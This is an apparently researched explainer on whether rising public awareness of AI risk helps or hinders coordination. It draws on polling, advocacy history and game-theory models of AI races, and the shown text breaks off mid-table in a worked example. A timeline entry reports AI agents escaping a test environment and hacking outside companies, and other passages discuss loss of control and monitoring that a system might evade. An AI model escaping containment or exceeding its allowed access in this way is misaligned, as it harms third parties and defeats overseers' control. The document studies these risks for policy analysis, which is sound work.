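# Does growing public awareness of AI risk improve or worsen coordination?

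## What would it mean for public awareness to help coordination?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI does harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. The harm could come from people misusing AI or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. For years the people who worried about this were mostly researchers, along with a few philosophers and donors, and many of them deliberately kept away from the public. Since 2023, and especially since September 2026, far more people, most of them not experts, have taken an interest. Specialists disagree about whether this wider interest makes it easier or harder to get the companies and governments in the AI race to accept limits.

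Some people think only public pressure will get AI companies and governments to coordinate. The frontier companies, which build the most capable models, have to satisfy investors, and governments want growth and military strength. On this view, researchers can offer good arguments but can't threaten either group, while voters and customers can. Noah Wilson, who argues for outreach, says that societies changed course on earlier existential dangers because public sentiment shifted and "forced institutions to respond", and that quiet conversations among experts had not been enough. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues more pragmatically in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, April 2026) that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups get involved will shape what it does.

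The other camp starts from what it sees as an attention hazard, the danger that a warning draws in people who would otherwise have ignored the technology. A public warning that superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all areas) could overturn the balance of power also reaches generals and venture capitalists, who may then pursue it. Public attention also makes the issue partisan, so a bill that might have passed unnoticed becomes associated with one party. Newcomers bring more popular aims, which can displace the original one (movement capture). Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), adds that a mass campaign would put at risk the credibility that makes quiet expert work possible.

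### Four things that "awareness" can mean

Part of this disagreement arises because people use "public awareness" to mean several different things. Strictly, public awareness is having heard of an AI risk and knowing roughly what it is. Concern is worrying about it. Salience is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, for example when they vote. Mobilisation is the step from concern to organised action, such as votes, protests, donations and lobbying. Each of these can increase without the next one increasing.

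ControlAI, a British nonprofit, illustrates the distance between awareness and coordination. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. That is at most a big gain in awareness, since views don't measure whether people worried afterwards or wrote to anyone. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, and describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) argues that campaigners who want the public to organise and vote should not open with extinction, even though it has worked well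 on politicians in private.

Mobilisation also pushes in different directions. AI executives and investors fund super PACs, which are US political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

### Who has to be convinced, and of what

Technical staff can refuse work, resign or sign statements, and their employers cannot easily replace them. Company leaders decide what to train and when to release it, within limits set by investors and competitors. Officials can impose rules on every company in a country at once. Voters have only indirect power, which depends on what officials and companies expect them to do.

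Some measures therefore don't need a mass public. ControlAI's team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a dinner with an elected official. The other guests offered only timid examples of what AI might do, and the official replied that superintelligence might wipe humanity out, starting "in as little as three years". This is one anecdote, and critics have told Soares that such officials may just be saying what they think their supporters want to hear. But it suggests that advocates can misjudge which audience still needs persuading.

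Researchers on AI governance use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which the people who matter for some drastic measure are worried enough that the measure becomes possible, though still not certain. Who matters depends on the measure. A safety agreement between companies might need only their leaders, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps the support of voters. The term applies whatever convinces them, such as an accident or a bestselling book, and whether opinion shifts suddenly or gradually. It doesn't imply that the moment will come, since AI might advance faster than opinion does.

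Even people who are fully convinced of the danger may fail to act. There may be too little time left to build the necessary institutions. People who realize how dangerous the technology could be often realize at the same time how lucrative or life-saving it could be, and may decide that the gamble is worth it. Governments can also distrust each other even when they are all convinced of the danger.

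### What counts as help

Coordination here means competitors accepting limits together that none would accept alone, whether by agreement, shared standards or law. Three outcomes matter.

- Restraint among companies and states. This covers delayed releases, treaties, and pacing, which is deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.
- Regulation, meaning rules with legal force. In the United States this includes the fight over federal preemption, where a federal law would override state laws on the same matter.
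- Investment in safety: the money, people and computing power that go into making AI systems controllable and checking that they are.

Safety measures don't always improve coordination. A legislature can pass a popular law about children and chatbots that has no effect on the race between AI companies, and a company can double its safety budget while speeding up development. A company that pauses alone shows restraint but isn't coordinating with anyone, though coordination may start that way. The fair test in each case is whether limits on AI development came sooner, were stricter or lasted longer than they would have without public involvement.

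### Why frightened competitors still race

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) uses some small game-theory models to work out when shared fear of the outcome would lead everyone in an AI race to stop.

Suppose two players in an ordinary arms race can each build a weapon at a cost of 1, and a player who builds alone takes the other's possessions, worth 10. A player who builds gains 9 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the other also builds. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talking doesn't fix it, because each player would break a promise to hold back.

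If there is also a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything both players own, building alone has an expected return of −1, which is worse than the 0 from joint restraint. But a player that holds back while the other builds loses 10, compared with an expected loss of 6 if it builds too. This makes it a trust game, in which each player prefers joint restraint to a joint race but holds back only if it expects the other to.

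Grace says these numbers are made up, but they illustrate what fear can and can't do. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust game once the players put the chance of disaster above 45%, and the threshold rises with the winner's advantage (how much better off the winner of the race is than the loser). Between 45% and 90%, both sides may still race however worried they are, because each lacks a reason to trust the other and may expect it to build. Each side must put the chance above 90% before building stops making sense whatever the other does.

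Real companies describe their position in similar terms. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Guardian in September 2023 that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause, but that "no company can pause alone". In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that companies and countries alike are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories mostly wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with a neutral party to verify that everybody had slowed down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that US companies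 may also avoid even useful joint safety work for fear of antitrust scrutiny, since regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back.

### How the warnings spread

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which took the argument from specialist blogs to the *New York Times* bestseller list. It also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted governments to step in if the companies could not agree on one.
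- May 2023: The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 2025: Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, among them five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right.
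- March 2026: Former presidents and prime ministers joined AI scientists in a declaration, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), which asked for urgency reflecting "both scientific evidence and public concern".
- April to July 2026: The alarming news came from the companies themselves. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), lists three disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. On 4 June it said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. "Pacing the Frontier" followed a week later.
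- September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and within days, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and rivals agreed.

The public's role in these appeals changed. In 2023 the signatories addressed companies and governments. The October 2025 statement made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban, so public opinion became part of the policy as well as a means of getting it adopted.

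### Why the field kept quiet, and why some of it stopped

Transformer says that people in AI safety initially tried to prevent disaster as quietly as possible, because they worried that the wrong kind of attention might start a race. At MIRI, the prevailing view for a long time was that talking about how powerful AI could become would just excite people and make them develop it faster.

By 2022 the habit of silence extended to the idea of slowing AI down, on which Grace observed a "quasi-taboo". Some of the reasons Grace collected were strategic: campaigning in the West would hand the lead to more reckless builders elsewhere, and it would turn AI researchers, many of them friends, into enemies. Others were about feasibility: if professors would not listen, the public surely wouldn't either. Still others were closer to temperament, such as a dislike of obstructing other people's projects or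 of sounding like a Luddite. On feasibility, Grace replied that convincing people "doesn't seem that hard", citing evidence that included conversations with taxi drivers and a makeup artist. This evidence is thin, but there was also very little evidence for the opposite belief.

MIRI's change of mind is the best documented. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. By about 2003 it had shifted to making such AI safe, and for two decades it mostly addressed people who might do technical work. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive explained that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed and that MIRI's leaders no longer expected anyone to find a technical solution in time. Meanwhile, the public had surprised them. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide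 halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and non-specialists' reactions struck MIRI as reasonable. So MIRI put policy and communications first. The aim stated in its communications strategy is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development altogether.

This is weaker evidence for outreach than it looks. MIRI's leaders thought such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and chose them because every other plan seemed worse. The update also prints an objection from a dissenter inside MIRI, who expected more from technical arguments aimed at officials and company decision-makers than from public campaigning. And the old worry about starting a race had lost much of its force because the race had already begun, not because anyone had refuted it.

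### Why cause is hard to establish

The main difficulty in judging whether public awareness helped is that advances in AI can drive both concern and policy, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. For example, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made MIRI's staff more pessimistic about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, but it also made the public and politicians more willing to listen. If a strict law had followed, public concern could easily have been given the credit, though officials might have been reacting directly to the models.

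The summer of 2026 has the same shape with more moving parts. By mid-July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all argued in writing for regulating frontier AI. That was two months before the September surge of public concern, so the surge can't have caused it, although the lower, steadier concern of earlier years might have contributed. Insiders also had technical reasons of their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), quotes, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.)

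They also had commercial and political reasons. Fortune (2026) remarked that the remedies in an essay Amodei published in January suited Anthropic's brand well, but did not call him insincere. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If that is right, public pressure mattered by making executives fear what Congress might do, and it may have produced statements more than restraint.

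AI companies and their employees also influence public concern. Coxon's resignation as an insider alarmed the public, and the companies' own disclosures did much to frighten people in the first place. Even if concern rose before companies changed their behaviour, the timing would therefore prove little about whether concern caused the change. Better evidence comes from cases where concern varied but the technology did not, such as experiments that show a warning to only some people, or comparisons between countries whose voters differ in how much they worry about the same models.

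## What does the public believe about AI risk, and what changes its mind?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. Several organisations ran national polls on the question in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The firm Public First ran the earliest for Politico, and the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes it. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran at the end of the month.

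| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Could future AI systems "potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
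| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults online and by phone | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

The 63% in the Politico poll and the 73% in Quinnipiac's come from very different questions. In the Politico poll, someone who sees a "moderate" risk might have 2% or 40% in mind. Quinnipiac asked about concern and put "could" next to "potentially", so a person who considers extinction a remote possibility can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". The strong answers, 38% very concerned and 17% almost certain, are the hardest to attribute to wording. At the other end, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% in the Politico poll saw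 a very small risk or none.

### How much did opinion move?

Less than the headlines suggest, at least on the questions that pollsters had asked before. Quinnipiac regularly asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose 11 points in a year, to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%. Americans had soured on AI well before Coxon resigned, and three weeks of talk about extinction didn't make them any gloomier about their daily lives. (Perhaps it shouldn't have, since the two subjects are rather different.)

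Questions about the pace of development are closer to the subject of the September warnings, and the answers show a similar pattern. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) got 71% on a similar question in early May. AP-NORC's 64% in late September falls between the two.

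The view that AI is advancing too quickly may have become more partisan. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov they held it. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans did. The apparent widening of the gap from 5 points to 22 could be partly an artefact, because the polls came from different pollsters and used different answer options. But other September polls also show a party gap. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

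The longest series of answers about extinction comes from a YouGov question that asks people how concerned they are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In spring 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. By November, YouGov (2023) had 43%. MarketingProfs gives 36% for a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024. Concern then rose again during 2025, according to YouGov (2025). So concern fell for a year and a half after the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction, even though the models kept getting better, which suggests that people got used to the warning.

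Quinnipiac's 73% can't be added to this series to show that concern has doubled, because the questions were worded differently. In 2023, when YouGov's question was producing figures in the forties, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 76% of voters thought AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the human race. Wording alone accounts for that gap of about 30 points, which is most of the apparent rise from 36% to 73%. YouGov's headline in September 2026 was that concerns were rising quickly, so there probably was a real increase, but we can't tell how large it was until someone repeats an old question.

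Polls that track opinion over several years also show conflicting trends. Since 2020, Research!America (2026) has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about risks such as job loss and data abuse, and the share choosing the risks has risen from about 33% to 49%. Yet Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that when voters were asked for their reactions to AI, the share who called it dangerous or said they were afraid fell from 16% in 2023 to 10% in June 2026. Few people mention fear unprompted, though most express it when a pollster asks about it.

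Britain has one of the better survey series outside the United States. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 72% of respondents said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. Britons are also unusually pessimistic about AI by European standards. On job security, YouGov gives Britain a net score of −56, against slightly positive scores in Italy and Spain. English-speaking countries were more negative than Western European ones on all 17 subjects in the YouGov survey. Public opinion of the same AI models can therefore differ widely between countries.

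### Where extinction ranks

Most people who worry about AI worry more about something other than extinction. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, compared with 41% about the end of the human race. Many people also see threats other than AI as likely causes of extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where respondents could pick up to three likely causes, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

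Job loss is the most widespread worry. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a steeper rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption.

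People also tend to worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In YouGov's open-ended interviews in Britain, 32% of respondents mentioned misuse such as fraud and deepfakes.

Still, 33% is a lot of people for an idea that most of them saw as science fiction a few years ago. People outside the United States also worry about loss of control. In a June 2026 Public First poll of at least 15 countries, including Nigeria, Vietnam and Poland, losing control of advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with jobs and misuse (GZERO Media, 2026). Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

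### Worry without priority

The gap between how many people worry about AI and how many treat it as a priority is clearest in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

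Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters treated AI as a political priority. Since 27% expect extinction and 25% expect it without prioritising AI, only about 2% do both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two priorities. Because the figures are rounded, there may be no real difference between the two groups.

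One explanation is that many respondents don't hold the belief very firmly. Jain's is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. He compares it with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that the move would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that a crisis will be what finally makes AI salient.

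The importance people gave to AI had been growing from a low base. In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-leaning polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Both polls predate September. The exit poll from November's midterms, which belongs in the discussion of politics, is a better guide to how voters acted on their concern afterwards.

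### What people would give up

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a poll presents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate one until developers prove safety. In a Data for Progress poll described by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. The Politico poll set a pause against the benefits of continuing, and 48% supported a pause while 31% supported continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop until safety could be evaluated while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

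So perhaps a third of the public wants a halt as its first choice, and another third will accept one if the alternative is carrying on as before. A politician could cite any of these polls to support stricter safety rules, but only some of them to claim a mandate for shutting down development.

Competition with China affects public opinion on AI less than American politicians often assume, provided the survey question doesn't mention losing. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, and they chose safety by 81% to 14% (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). When AP-NORC asked which aims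 the government should treat as highly important, about 8 in 10 people named keeping AI under human control and slightly fewer than half named competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

But only 43% of respondents in the Politico poll said it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in order to make AI safer, while 37% would rather take risks to keep the lead. These figures come from a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet whose other figures for the poll match those in Western reports. The 67-point margin shrinks to 6 points when the question mentions falling behind. None of the four questions covered a limit that China would also accept, which is the case that matters most for coordination.

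*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) comes closer to measuring trade-offs, because its respondents had to choose between whole proposals. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent saw two made-up proposals for regulating AI and picked one. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the features were random, the researchers can work out how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being picked, without asking people to explain their choices.

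Safety mattered most when people chose between proposals. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that favoured innovation, or roughly 56% to 44%. Government control and international rules each raised a proposal's chances by about a quarter as much. The preference for safety held in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

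The results for international rules are less encouraging for supporters of a treaty. Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

Political ideology made no difference to which proposals people liked, but people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more. This fits the idea that growing awareness of risk produces demand for regulation, though a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else did. Since legislators and executives mostly come from this group, politicians who judge public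 opinion by the people they know will underestimate the demand for caution.

This applies only partly to catastrophic risk. The proposals involved no trade-offs, the survey predates the autumn of 2026 by nine months, and the respondents were thinking about managers, police and drones rather than superintelligence.

### What the public gets wrong, and what it can't judge

Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. In Pew's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Fewer experts expected AI to lead to job losses, at 39% compared with 64% of the public. Despite these differences, more than half of each group feared that the government would regulate AI too little.

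The gap on extinction is smaller and harder to describe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, which is fairly described as a "moderate" risk. Sputnik reports that two Anthropic employees in the September debate put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. The 17% of Americans who are almost certain of doom are far more pessimistic than that, while the 22% who see little or no risk are less worried than many of the people building the systems. Both expert surveys are old for this field, and researchers may well have changed their minds since.

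Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably make people less worried about it. In the late-2024 YouGov survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI. Self-declared knowledge is a poor measure, and alarmed people may read more about AI, but neither result fits the theory that public fear comes from ignorance.

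Some of the public's apparent errors may not be errors. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, and Axios points out that research suggests a smaller share of jobs has actually been lost. But the poll also counts people who only know someone who lost a job, so its figure would be higher even if every answer were accurate. If one worker in 200 had lost a job to AI, and each person knew 60 workers, about a quarter of people would know someone who had. Respondents may still be blaming AI for ordinary layoffs, but the 27% figure doesn't prove that they are.

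Voters cannot judge whether a particular model is safe to release, or whether a company's monitoring would catch a system that was trying to evade it. They seem to know this. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people most wanted international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists to decide on advanced AI, with technology companies fourth. The 86% who support independent standards are asking for someone competent to check these things.

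It is less clear whom they would trust to set up such a body. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either party. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the Politico sample thought those leaders sincerely believed their warnings about extinction, and only 26% dismissed the warnings as marketing. People can distrust an executive and still treat the executive's fear as evidence, and they may give it more weight because voicing it goes against the company's interest.

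### Do warnings change minds?

Some critics of extinction warnings say that they distract from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more to begin with. This is good evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, though a few headlines have a much weaker effect than a month of news coverage. It is little evidence about whether the warnings distract legislatures, where bills compete for time.

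Arguments seem to change people's minds even less than headlines do. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarises an experiment in which AI Impacts, a research group that Grace leads, showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. Respondents who read only the arguments raised their estimates of existential risk by 1.3% on average. When respondents also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. That should worry campaigners, because their opponents will make counterarguments in a real political debate. Whether respondents answered with a slider, buttons or a text box also affected both their first estimate and how far it moved, which is a reason to be more cautious about reading precise probabilities into a poll.

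*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which draws on research by Seismic, argues more broadly against leading with extinction. It says that people avoid thinking about death, are bad at imagining exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and those about existential risk had the least.

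The 2026 polls support half of this. The Argument's figures clearly show that people can accept the extinction claim and do nothing about it, and jobs and misuse still outrank rogue AI when pollsters make people choose. But September's AP-NORC poll suggests that the paper draws too sharp a contrast between remote catastrophe and concrete harm. Around 8 in 10 people called keeping AI under human control a high priority, about the same share as for protecting workers, and each had similar support among Democrats and Republicans. "Human control" is a vague phrase that could cover anything from a rogue superintelligence to a chatbot that refuses to pass a caller to a person. Even so, a campaign against loss of control may only have to talk less about death, rather than switch to talking about jobs.

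None of these surveys can show whether people will act. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, for its story on the poll. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he then raised a more catastrophic fear by bringing up *The Terminator*, but he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

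## Do models of an AI race predict that more fear brings more restraint?

Models of an AI race predict that more fear brings more restraint only within limits, which depend on what the competitors believe about each other. In Grace's examples with made-up payoffs, mild fear changed nothing, stronger fear made joint restraint possible, and only extreme fear made a competitor stop regardless of what the other did. The same pattern mostly holds in fuller models. They also show what shifts the thresholds between these levels of fear, and a public warning can shift several thresholds in the direction that makes restraint harder.

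### A race in which losing can be as bad as disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones start from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and it chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

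A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI ends in disaster, and 1 minus the team's "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. A team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win, but its win is also more likely to end in disaster, and in equilibrium these two effects balance. Adding teams usually reduces safety, and greater enmity between teams always does. Teams are more careful when winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

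Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give complete safety and no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. With five teams, the corresponding figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. A team that knows no capabilities faces a wide range of possible rivals, so a small cut in safety probably won't decide the race. A team that knows it is weak can win only against other weak teams, and cuts its precautions to beat them. Two teams that know they are almost equally capable can see that a small cut will decide the race.

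This information is about rivals' progress. Every team in the model already understands the danger perfectly, so the result isn't a reason to avoid warning people about it. But the result does suggest that how people are warned matters, because several of the alarms of 2026 were announcements of what one company's models could do. An announcement that frightens the public also shows competitors how far behind they are.

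The model is of little use for studying fear itself. Armstrong and colleagues fix the payoff from disaster at 0, which is also what a team with full enmity gets from losing, so no team in the model can come to fear disaster more than such a team fears losing.

### Adding a catastrophe worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that floor. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution but can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. A racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Four quantities describe the situation.

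- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is how bad a loss of control would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries suffer it, whoever caused it.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how loosely capability determines the winner. When σ is close to 0, the slightest lead settles the race.

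In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the two countries always builds superintelligence, so σ measures how much luck matters in the race. They describe σ instead as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A country that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ), so racing improves its odds a lot when σ is small but only a little when σ is large.

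A country deciding whether to pause weighs the gains from racing against the risks. Let P be its chance of winning when both countries race or both pause. That chance rises to P_R if it races while its rival pauses, and falls to P_S if it pauses while its rival races.

Against a pausing rival, racing gains W × (P_R − P). It risks 0.15 × (1 + C) × P_R, because a racer that wins has a 15% chance of forfeiting the prize, worth 1, and suffering C on top. Pausing is therefore the better reply when

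C > W × (P_R − P) / (0.15 × P_R) − 1.

This is the joint-pause threshold. Against a racing rival, racing gains 0.85 × W × (P − P_S) and adds a risk of only 0.15 × (1 + C) × P_S. The added risk is small because a country's own pause prevents a catastrophe only if that country goes on to win, and a pausing country seldom beats a racing one. So a country pauses alone only when

C > 0.85 × W × (P − P_S) / (0.15 × P_S) − 1,

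and this lone-pause threshold is usually much higher. Since P can differ between the two countries, each has its own pair of thresholds, and four outcomes are possible.

- Both race, because at least one of them would break a joint pause and the other won't pause alone.
- Both pause, because at least one would pause whatever happened and the other prefers to join it.
- They play a trust game, in which each would join a pause but neither would pause alone.
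- The leader pauses while the laggard races. The leader will probably win anyway and has little to gain from hurrying, while the laggard's only hope is speed.

### A worked example

In a simplified case, the two countries are level. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. A country that races beats one that pauses 90% of the time, and a winner that raced loses control 15% of the time. The payoffs to one country are then as follows.

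| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
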